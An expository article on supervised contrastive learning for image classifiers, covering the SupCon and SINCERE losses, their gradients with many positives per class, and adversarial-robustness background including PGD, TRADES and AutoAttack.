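# Supervised contrastive learning with many positives per class, and its use for robustness to adversarial perturbation

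## Background: embeddings, contrastive losses and adversarial examples

Supervised contrastive learning is a method of training a neural network on labelled data, most often images. Ordinary training adjusts the network to label each input correctly. Contrastive training works on the list of numbers that the network computes for each input before producing a label. It moves the lists for inputs of the same class closer together and the lists for inputs of different classes further apart. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) gave the method its present form in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*.

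Someone with access to an image classifier can change the label it gives a picture by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Since 2021, several research groups have tried to fix this well-known weakness by adding altered pictures to the training batch and having the contrastive loss treat them as further members of the original picture's class. This approach draws on research on contrastive losses and on adversarial attacks, which developed mostly separately, and evaluating it requires some knowledge of both.

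### From picture to embedding

For example, a network might classify pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Nearly all of this network is the encoder, which turns a picture $x$ into a feature vector $h = f(x)$. If the encoder is a ResNet-50, a common design for image networks, $h$ has 2,048 entries. A single linear layer then computes one score per class from $h$, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. An attacker's changes to the picture can therefore affect the answer only by changing $h$.

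A contrastive loss needs a measure of how close two feature vectors are. The usual choice is cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores length. Most methods therefore scale every vector to length one, which places all of them on the surface of a sphere and reduces cosine similarity to a plain dot product. The scaled vector on which one computes the loss is the embedding.

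A projection head, a small network $g$ with one hidden layer, usually sits between the encoder and the loss. It maps the encoder's output $h$ to the embedding $z = g(h)$, often a vector of only 128 numbers, and the loss acts on $z$. After contrastive training, researchers discard the head, freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on $h$. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, tested this arrangement in SimCLR, their method for learning image features without labels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a head with a hidden layer beat a linear head by about 3% and no head by more than 10%. A classifier also did more than 10% better on $h$ than on $z$. *An Empirical Study on Improving SimCLR's Nonlinear Projection Head using Pretrained Autoencoder* (2024) reviews the later literature and likewise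 concludes that heads improve the encoder's features.

To explain why the discarded head helps so much, Chen and colleagues conjecture that the loss removes information from $z$ about whatever varies between two versions of a picture. They suggest that most of this removal happens in the head, so $h$ keeps more of the information. To check, they trained small networks to predict from $h$ or $z$ what had been done to a picture. For rotation, where chance is 25%, accuracy was 67.6% from $h$ and 25.6% from $z$. For whether a picture contained added random noise, where chance is 50%, accuracy was 99.5% from $h$ and 59.6% from $z$.

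That noise result matters for robustness because the final classifier uses $h$, which can carry a clear trace of pixel noise that has nearly vanished from $z$. A contrastive loss may therefore bring a clean image and its attacked version together in $z$ while leaving them apart in $h$. Random noise is much milder than an attack, so the experiment only makes this plausible, but it is a reason to check which layer the loss acts on in any robust contrastive method.

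### The self-supervised contrastive loss

The simplest version of the loss needs no labels. Take a batch of $N$ pictures and make two randomly altered copies of each by cropping, shifting colours and blurring. This gives $2N$ views. Pick one of them, number $i$, as the anchor. Its positive, number $j(i)$, is the other view of the same picture, and the remaining $2N-2$ views are its negatives. The loss for this anchor is

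$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_{j(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

where the sum covers all $2N-1$ other views and $\tau$ is the temperature. One can think of it as a multiple-choice test. Given the anchor, the fraction is the probability that goes to its true partner, and the loss falls towards zero as that probability approaches one. Every view takes a turn as anchor, and the total loss combines all of them.

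Lowering the temperature $\tau$ gives more weight to the negatives most similar to the anchor. If one negative has similarity 0.9 to the anchor and another has 0.5, the closer one contributes $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as much to the sum at $\tau = 1$ and $e^{4} \approx 55$ times as much at $\tau = 0.1$. The gradient pushes the anchor away from each negative in proportion to that negative's share of the sum, so at a low temperature nearly all of the push comes from the few negatives most similar to the anchor. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues measured classification accuracies of 58.0% at $\tau = 1$, 60.7% at 0.5, 64.4% at 0.1 and 59.7% at 0.05. The network was better at picking out the positive at 0.05 than at 0.1, but its features were worse for classification, so doing well on the contrastive task does not guarantee useful features.

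This loss has two forerunners, the triplet loss and the N-pairs loss. The triplet loss compares an anchor $u$ with one positive $v^+$ and one negative $v^-$. It equals $\max(0,\; u\cdot v^- - u\cdot v^+ + m)$, so it is zero once $u\cdot v^+$ exceeds $u\cdot v^-$ by at least the margin $m$. Training with only one negative per update tended to converge slowly, so Sohn's *Improved Deep Metric Learning with Multi-class N-pair Loss Objective* introduced the N-pairs loss, which extends the comparison to $N-1$ negatives at once.

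The label-free loss is flawed for classification because it pushes apart the embeddings of images from the same class. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 pictures, each anchor has 1,022 negatives, and with evenly mixed classes about 102 of them show the anchor's own class. The SupCon loss of Khosla and colleagues removes these false negatives by using the labels to count every same-class view in the batch as a positive.

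### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a small fixed budget, so as to make the network err. The rules that say which changes are allowed make up the threat model. The most common one for CIFAR-10 permits a change to every colour value of every pixel, but by no more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the budget is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. If the network correctly assigns $x$ to class $y$, and $s_k$ is its score for class $k$, then $x'$ is an adversarial example when

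$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d, \qquad \arg\max_k s_k(x') \neq y.$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072. Some papers set the budget at 0.031, slightly below 8/255. A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker sees only the outputs.

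Finding such an input is an optimisation problem: stay inside the budget and make the network's loss as large as possible. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the workhorse of the field. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

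where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ is normally the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Each step moves every colour value by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or out of the valid range. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255, seven of them during training and twenty for testing. PGD-20, which turns up throughout the literature, means twenty steps.

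An attack such as PGD might get stuck at a poor solution, which would make its results less trustworthy. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that the final losses were very similar, although the points it reached were far apart. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture holds up reasonably well for networks like the ones they trained, but later testing showed that it fails badly for some others.

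### Training against attacks

The same optimisation view yields the main defence. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even on the worst allowed version of each picture:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Each step of adversarial training runs PGD against the current network to perturb a batch, then updates the weights on that batch as if it were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem implies that this update follows a descent direction when the inner maximum is exact and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

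Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. A network trained with a single large gradient step at this budget overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD. Network size also matters, and very small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every picture the same label. Even when the procedure works, it lowers accuracy on clean pictures. The wide CIFAR-10 network fell from 95.2% to 87.3% on clean pictures, while reaching 45.8% under PGD-20.

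Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, based a method on this trade-off. They split the error under attack into the error on clean inputs and the share of inputs that the network gets right but that lie within the attacker's reach of a decision boundary. The two can conflict sharply. In their toy example, points lie on a line and their class alternates in stripes exactly as wide as the attacker's perturbation budget. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean points but fails on every attacked one, while a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, attacked or not.

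Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), p_\theta(x'))\right].$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ denotes the network's class probabilities for $x$. The left-hand term penalizes errors on clean images, and the right-hand term penalizes differences between clean and adversarial predictions, without using the label $y$. Plain adversarial training searches for the perturbation that most reduces the probability of the correct class, whereas TRADES searches for the one that most changes the predicted probabilities. The TRADES search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of $x$, because at $x$ itself the difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. The weight $1/\lambda$ controls how much the second term counts relative to the first. When Zhang and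 colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 44.7% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.7%.

Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. In the formula given by *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), MART computes the classification term on the adversarial picture and multiplies the disagreement penalty by one minus the true class's probability on the clean picture. The penalty therefore counts most for pictures the network already gets wrong.

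Both methods already use the idea of pair agreement, meaning that a picture and its perturbed version should be treated alike. They apply it to the class probabilities, while a contrastive loss can apply it to the features. These requirements differ because two feature vectors can be some distance apart and still produce nearly the same probabilities.

### AutoAttack

A weak attack makes any network look robust, so a robustness figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the true class a probability very close to one, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero and gives PGD no direction for its next step. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient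 was zero at almost every pixel. Dividing the network's scores by a constant, which does not change any predicted label, was enough to make the attack work again.

Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, checks progress at set intervals, and when progress stalls it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.
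- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this is the gap between the true class's score and the best other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, with a minus sign in front. Multiplying all scores by ten leaves it unchanged, so inflated confidence can't hide the gradient. The targeted version aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
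- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, rather than the most damaging change within the budget.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It is a black-box random search that makes up to 5,000 queries to the network and needs only the output scores.

The mixture matters because each attack performs poorly against some defences. Across the defences that Croce and Hein tested, robust accuracy measured with APGD-CE alone was up to 89 percentage points higher than with the best single attack. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for the targeted DLR attack. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a determined attacker might still do better. The public leaderboard RobustBench therefore lists the best known robustness estimate for each defence alongside the AutoAttack figure. It covered more than 120 defences when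 *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) drew on it.

An image counts as correct under AutoAttack only if the network withstands all four members, and a simple inequality follows. Every image that one member breaks is also broken for AutoAttack, so

$$\text{accuracy under AutoAttack} \;\le\; \min_k\; \text{accuracy under member } k.$$

Accuracy under AutoAttack can be lower than under any of its component attacks, because different attacks break different images. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 defence kept 39.99% accuracy under APGD-CE, 32.34% under the DLR attack, 79.28% under FAB and 20.44% under Square Attack, but 18.50% under AutoAttack.

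AutoAttack includes a Square Attack with 5,000 queries, so a network's accuracy under AutoAttack should not be higher than its accuracy under Square Attack alone. If a paper reports 50% under AutoAttack and 45% under Square Attack, for the same network on the same images at the same budget, then at least one of the numbers is wrong or the two tests were not what they appear to be. A separate Square Attack with far more than 5,000 queries is stronger than the one in AutoAttack and could legitimately give a lower accuracy. Random search also varies a little from run to run, which can explain a gap of a few tenths of a point but not a gap of five points under matching settings.

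## How the loss handles many positives

In self-supervised training, each anchor has one positive, the other view of the same picture. With labels, an anchor can have a hundred positives, and the loss has to combine them into a single number. Khosla and colleagues compared two versions of the loss that differ only in whether the average over positives is taken outside or inside the logarithm. The version with the average inside scored eleven points lower on ImageNet.

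### The training procedure

Khosla and colleagues keep SimCLR's two augmented views per image, its encoder, the projection head that they later discard, and the linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder. They give each view the label of its source image, and they scale the encoder's output to length one as well as the projection head's. The finished network has the same number of parameters as a conventional classifier with the same encoder.

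For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the contrastive stage ran for 350 passes through the data with 6,144 images per batch and a temperature of 0.1, though 200 passes were probably enough. The linear classifier needs as few as ten more passes. Training it alongside the encoder, while blocking its gradient from reaching the encoder, gives roughly the same accuracy. Khosla and colleagues kept the stages separate so that any gain would come from the contrastive loss alone.

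Splitting training into two stages doesn't help by itself. Resetting the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy, then refitting that layer on the frozen encoder, lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 73.7%.

Fitting a separate classifier after contrastive training is still common. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) does this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, applying the loss to a 128-number projection and then fitting a classifier to the encoder's 512 features. But the step may be unnecessary. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) prove that the SupCon objective optimises, throughout training, a classifier whose weights are the mean embeddings of the classes. In their experiments, using those means directly matched the accuracy of a trained linear classifier and saved hours of computation. They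 call the linear stage "redundant and harmful". The matching accuracy is evidence that the stage is redundant. By "harmful", they mean that a classifier with unconstrained weights and biases can distort the arrangement of the classes.

### Averaging outside or inside the logarithm

Let $P(i)$ be the set of positives for anchor $i$, meaning every other view in the batch with the same label, and let $|P(i)|$ be their number. It includes the second view of the anchor's own picture. For any other view $a$, define its share as

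$$q_{ia} = \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}{\sum_{b \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_b/\tau)}.$$

The shares of all the other views add up to one. The two losses for anchor $i$ are then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out},i} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log q_{ip}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{in},i} = -\log\left(\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} q_{ip}\right).$$

With a single positive, both losses reduce to the self-supervised loss. With several, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ depends on the total probability assigned to the positives, while $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ computes a loss for each positive separately and averages them. If the model assigns all the probability to one positive, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ is at its minimum but $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ is infinite.

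Neither loss can fall below $\log |P(i)|$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ reaches this lower bound whenever the positives' probabilities sum to 1, however uneven they are, while $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ also requires them to be equal.

Jensen's inequality puts the two losses in order. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p} q_{ip}\right) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p} \log q_{ip}.$$

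Negating both sides reverses the inequality and gives $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in},i} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{out},i}$, with equality when all positives have the same share. Older copies of the paper contain a sign error at this point, which Khosla and colleagues later corrected. They say one would expect $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ to be the better loss because it is an upper bound on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$. This argument is weak, since being larger doesn't make a loss better for training.

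*Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2022) derives the inequalities between similarities that each loss approximately enforces. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$, at least one positive must be more similar to the anchor than every negative is, but the rest of the class can lie anywhere. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$, every positive must be more similar to the anchor than every negative is, and all positives must be equally similar to the anchor.

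On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ reached 78.7% accuracy and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ reached 67.4%. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ did worse than SimCLR, which uses no labels during contrastive training and is listed at 70.2% in the same paper. Khosla and colleagues dropped $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ after this comparison, and "SupCon loss" has since meant $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$.

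### What each loss does to the anchor

The gradient shows where those eleven points plausibly went. Both losses contain the logarithm of the sum over all other views, and they differ in what they subtract from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out},i} = \log\sum_{a \ne i} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau} - \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p} \frac{z_i \cdot z_p}{\tau},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in},i} = \log\sum_{a \ne i} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau} - \log\sum_{p} e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau} + \log|P(i)|.$$

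Differentiating the shared first term with respect to $z_i$ gives $\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_a q_{ia} z_a$, an average of all the other embeddings weighted by their shares. Differentiating the subtracted term gives an average over the positives alone. Writing $n$ for the negatives and collecting terms,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left\{\sum_{p} (q_{ip} - X_{ip})\, z_p + \sum_{n} q_{in}\, z_n\right\},$$

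where

$$X_{ip}^{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{|P(i)|}, \qquad X_{ip}^{\text{in}} = \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{p'} \exp(z_i \cdot z_{p'}/\tau)}.$$

Training moves the anchor against the gradient. A negative coefficient in front of an embedding therefore pulls the anchor towards it, and a positive coefficient pushes the anchor away. (This covers only the anchor's own term in the loss. The same embedding also appears as a positive or a negative in the terms of other anchors.)

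As an example, set the temperature to 0.5 and give the anchor two positives, at similarities 0.9 and 0.2, and two negatives, at 0.5 and −0.1. Dividing by the temperature and exponentiating gives 6.050, 1.492, 2.718 and 0.819, which add up to 11.078. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ is then 1.305 and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ is 1.078, in the order that Jensen's inequality requires. The coefficients, leaving out the common factor $1/\tau$, are:

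| View | Similarity | Share | Coefficient, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ | Coefficient, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near positive | 0.9 | 0.546 | +0.046 | −0.256 |
| Distant positive | 0.2 | 0.135 | −0.365 | −0.063 |
| Near negative | 0.5 | 0.245 | +0.245 | +0.245 |
| Distant negative | −0.1 | 0.074 | +0.074 | +0.074 |

Both losses give the negatives the same push, and the coefficients on the two positives add up to −0.319 in both columns, so the losses differ only in how they divide the pull between the positives. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ puts four fifths of it on the positive that is already near, so the close pair gets closer while the distant positive stays roughly where it was. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ pulls hard towards the distant positive and pushes very slightly away from the near one.

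Khosla and colleagues attribute the difference to the position of the factor $1/|P(i)|$. Inside the logarithm, it adds only the constant $\log|P(i)|$, which doesn't affect the gradient, so nothing corrects for whichever positives dominate the batch. They also show that replacing every positive with the average positive turns the $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ gradient into the $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ gradient, and they credit this averaging with stabilising training. They offer this explanation as a conjecture, though the worked example and Barbano and colleagues' inequalities are both consistent with it.

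The loss pushes the anchor slightly away from a near positive whenever that positive's share of the total probability exceeds $1/|P(i)|$. This threshold is one half with two positives but only one per cent with a hundred.

### Why hard examples count for more

A positive is hard when it lies far from the anchor, and a negative is hard when it lies close. Older methods such as the triplet loss work well only with a separate search for hard examples. Khosla and colleagues show that SupCon automatically gives these examples more weight because it scales embeddings to length one.

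Let $w_i$ be the output of the projection head before scaling, so that $z_i = w_i/\|w_i\|$. The chain rule multiplies the gradient above by

$$\frac{1}{\|w_i\|}\left(I - z_i z_i^{\top}\right),$$

which removes the part of each embedding that points along $z_i$. Stretching or shrinking $w_i$ changes nothing after scaling, so only sideways movement matters. What remains of a view $a$ has length $\sqrt{1-(z_i\cdot z_a)^2}$. For a positive that nearly coincides with the anchor this is close to zero, and for one at right angles it is one.

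In the example, the factor is 0.44 for the near positive and 0.98 for the distant one. The $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ push on the near positive shrinks from 0.046 to 0.020, while the pull towards the distant positive barely changes, at 0.358. The same factor makes the $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ pulls more even, but the pull towards the near positive (0.112) is still larger than the pull towards the distant one (0.062).

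For negatives, the size of the push depends mostly on the share, which grows exponentially with similarity. The sideways factor reduces the push when a negative lies very close to the anchor. At a temperature of 0.1, the push keeps growing until the similarity reaches about 0.95, so in practice the closest negatives get the largest push.

Adding negatives to the batch also strengthens the pull towards a hard positive, because it reduces that positive's share and so brings its coefficient closer to $-1/|P(i)|$. Under $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$, adding positives creates more directions of pull but weakens each one, because the coefficient pulling towards any single positive can never be larger than $1/|P(i)|$. Khosla and colleagues say that more positives also strengthen the pull towards a hard positive, but their expression leaves out a factor that shrinks as the number of positives grows.

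Khosla and colleagues found that a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1 worked best for ResNet-50, and that choosing the temperature well improved accuracy by nearly 3 points. Much lower temperatures made training numerically unstable. The gradient also scales as $1/\tau$, so they multiply the loss by $\tau$ to control the size of the updates.

### Accuracy compared with cross-entropy

With a ResNet-50 encoder, Khosla and colleagues reported these classification accuracies, in per cent:

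| Dataset | SimCLR (no labels) | Cross-entropy | SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.7 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.2 | 78.2 | 78.7 |

SupCon scores higher on all three datasets, by about one point on the CIFAR sets and half a point on ImageNet. The ImageNet margin depends on the baseline. It is 1.1 points over Khosla and colleagues' own cross-entropy run with the same augmentation policy, which reached 77.6%, but only 0.1 points over a published cross-entropy result of 78.6% that used CutMix, an augmentation that pastes patches of one picture into another. On the much deeper ResNet-200, SupCon scored 81.4%, against 80.9% for their own cross-entropy run.

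SupCon processes two views of every image, so its advantage over cross-entropy might simply come from more computation. Khosla and colleagues tested this by giving cross-entropy a larger batch or longer training, and neither helped. Doubling the batch to 12,288 images gave 77.5% accuracy, and extending training to 1,400 passes gave 77.0%.

Another worry is that training details matter more than the loss. SupCon's ImageNet accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 78.7% depending on the optimisers used for the two stages, and using different augmentation policies for the encoder and the classifier could lower it by three points. Both effects are larger than SupCon's lead over cross-entropy. But when Khosla and colleagues changed the augmentation, optimiser or learning rate one at a time, SupCon's accuracy varied less than that of cross-entropy, so its lead doesn't seem to depend on one favourable setting.

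The gain also did not transfer to other tasks. After fine-tuning on twelve other image datasets, the ResNet-50 trained with SupCon averaged 84.27%, compared with 84.67% for cross-entropy and 84.81% for SimCLR.

All of this dates from 2020, but a later paper closely reproduced SupCon's CIFAR accuracy. While testing their own loss in *SINCERE*, Feeney and Hughes (2023) retrained SupCon and got 95.78% on CIFAR-10 and 75.96% on CIFAR-100, both within 0.6 points of the original figures. They ran no cross-entropy baseline, so their work confirms SupCon's accuracy but not its margin over cross-entropy.

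*On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) trains ResNet-50 models with SupCon, cross-entropy and two other contrastive losses on five datasets, up to the full ImageNet, and tracks how closely the resulting representations align.

Work by Koromilas and colleagues gives more direct evidence about where SupCon's advantage comes from. They modify cross-entropy by scaling both the features and each class's weight vector to length one, and by adding other elements of contrastive learning. NTCE, one of their two losses, uses a class's weight vector as the anchor and trains it to match its image against all the others in the batch, which gives many more comparisons than there are classes. Both losses outperformed ordinary cross-entropy on four benchmarks, including ImageNet, and improved accuracy on transfer tasks by a relative average of 5.5%. Neither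 loss compares pairs of images, so part of SupCon's advantage over cross-entropy may also come from fixed-length vectors and many negatives, and pulling same-class images together may account for less of it than the name suggests. A proper test would require training with SupCon, NTCE and cross-entropy under the same recipe, with equal tuning.

### How many positives an anchor has

Batch size and the number of classes together fix how many positives an anchor can expect. Suppose a batch holds $N$ images drawn evenly from $C$ classes. The anchor always has the other view of its own picture. Each of the remaining $N-1$ images shares its class with probability $1/C$ and brings two views, so on average

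$$\mathbb{E}\,|P(i)| = 1 + \frac{2(N-1)}{C}.$$

In Khosla and colleagues' ImageNet runs, with 6,144 images per batch and 1,000 classes, each anchor has about 13 positives on average. With 512 images per batch, the average is about 103 on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100. With two classes and the same batch size, it is 512, half of all the views.

To test how much the number of positives matters, Khosla and colleagues capped it at $k$ per anchor on ImageNet. They also removed the surplus positives from the denominator so that they wouldn't act as negatives.

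| Maximum positives per anchor | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | No cap (about 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, % | 69.3 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 78.5 |

Going from one positive to three gains 7.3 points, while going from seven to thirteen gains 0.1. This looks more like a large jump followed by a plateau than the steady benefit Khosla and colleagues describe. They equate the one-positive case with SimCLR, where other images of the anchor's class remain in the denominator as false negatives. Part of the 7.3-point gain may therefore come from no longer pushing those images away, rather than from pulling them closer.

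The N-pairs loss did much worse, at 57.4% with the same encoder and batch size. It also uses one positive per anchor, but takes it from a different picture of the same class, and it has no temperature parameter, which is equivalent to $\tau = 1$. Khosla and colleagues attribute the result to a combination of the missing second view, the high temperature and the shortage of positives. Having only one positive can't explain the whole deficit, because the one-positive run above still reached 69.3%. The temperature probably explains a good part of it, since SimCLR lost more than six points in Chen and colleagues' tests when they raised the temperature from 0.1 to 1.

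A memory of stored embeddings can supply enough positives without large batches. With 256 ImageNet images per batch, the formula gives an average of 1.5 positives per anchor, and more than three quarters of anchors have no positive except their own second view. Khosla and colleagues made up for this by storing 8,192 embeddings, which the loss uses as extra comparisons and which take up very little space at 128 numbers each. A memory of that size holds about eight embeddings from any given class, which brings the average anchor to nearly ten positives, well into the plateau of the capping experiment. The run fitted on eight graphics cards and reached 79.1% accuracy, slightly better than the 78.7% from batches of 6,144 without a memory.

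CIFAR-10 has about a hundred positives per anchor, far more than in the ImageNet experiment. With that many, the loss's slight push apart between members of the same class becomes more of a concern.

### Removing the push between same-class examples

Feeney and Hughes trace this push to the denominator of the SupCon loss. When the loss compares an anchor dog with one other dog, the denominator also includes every remaining dog in the batch, and a term that appears only in the denominator acts as a negative. In their notation, the coefficient on a same-class embedding can range from $-1/|P|$, the strongest pull, to $1 - 1/|P|$, the strongest push, where $|P|$ is the number of positives. As $|P|$ grows, the maximum pull shrinks and the maximum push increases.

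Their replacement, SINCERE, deletes the other positives from the denominator:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SINCERE},i} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau) + \sum_{n}\exp(z_i\cdot z_n/\tau)}.$$

Each positive is now contrasted only with the negatives. The coefficient for any positive pair lies between −1 and 0, so same-class embeddings never repel each other. In the worked example, the loss becomes 0.838, and the coefficients on the near and distant positives become −0.184 and −0.352. Both positives now attract the anchor, and the distant one still does so more strongly. This loss takes no more computation than SupCon.

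Feeney and Hughes derive the formula from a guessing game. Someone reveals all the members of a class in the batch except one, and the model has to pick the missing member from what is left. The fraction in SINCERE is the probability of picking correctly. The corresponding fraction in SupCon isn't a probability over the candidates, because its values add up to less than one. The game also implies a limit on how low the loss can go:

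$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SINCERE}} \;\ge\; \log|\mathcal{N}| - \left(\mathrm{KL}(p^-\|p^+) + \mathrm{KL}(p^+\|p^-)\right).$$

Here $|\mathcal{N}|$ is the number of negatives, $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the distributions of images inside and outside the class, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. More negatives make the task harder and raise the limit, while a more distinctive class lowers it.

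Barbano and colleagues had removed the same terms a year before SINCERE, in a loss called ε-SupInfoNCE that also enforces a margin ε between positives and negatives. The two losses are identical when ε is zero, but Barbano's group recommended larger values and didn't test zero for image classification.

The word "repulsion" slightly overstates what SupCon does to positives. Their coefficients in the gradient always sum to zero or less, so the class as a whole still attracts the anchor. The extra terms redistribute that attraction from near positives to distant ones, which is the equalising condition that Barbano and colleagues identified. SINCERE's change to the negatives may matter more. For example, in a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images at a temperature of 0.1, with all 103 positives at similarity 1 and all 920 negatives at 0.5, the coefficients on the negatives sum to 0.06 under SupCon and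 0.86 under SINCERE. The well-placed positives dominate SupCon's denominator and leave little force for separating classes that are still fairly close. Feeney and Hughes also make this point, but discuss it less than the repulsion.

Their measurements fit this account. For each test image, they found the most similar training image from its own class and the most similar one from any other class. On CIFAR-10, the own-class similarities were close to 1 under both losses. The other-class similarities were mostly between 0.7 and 0.85 under SupCon and between 0 and 0.25 under SINCERE. The table shows the gap between the median own-class and other-class similarities, along with the accuracy of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image. CIFAR-2 contains only the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

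| Dataset | Gap, SupCon | Gap, SINCERE | Accuracy, SupCon | Accuracy, SINCERE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.410 | 0.972 | 92.15% | 92.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.270 | 0.854 | 95.53% | 95.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.438 | 0.454 | 76.54% | 76.23% |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.026 | 0.154 | 71.32% | 71.18% |

The gap widens on every dataset, and most on the two with the most positives per anchor. Accuracy hardly changes, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Accuracy is also similar with a linear classifier, at 95.93% for SINCERE and 95.78% for SupCon on CIFAR-10. Feeney and Hughes tuned the temperature separately for each loss, and temperature affects how far apart embeddings end up, so some of the widening could come from that choice.

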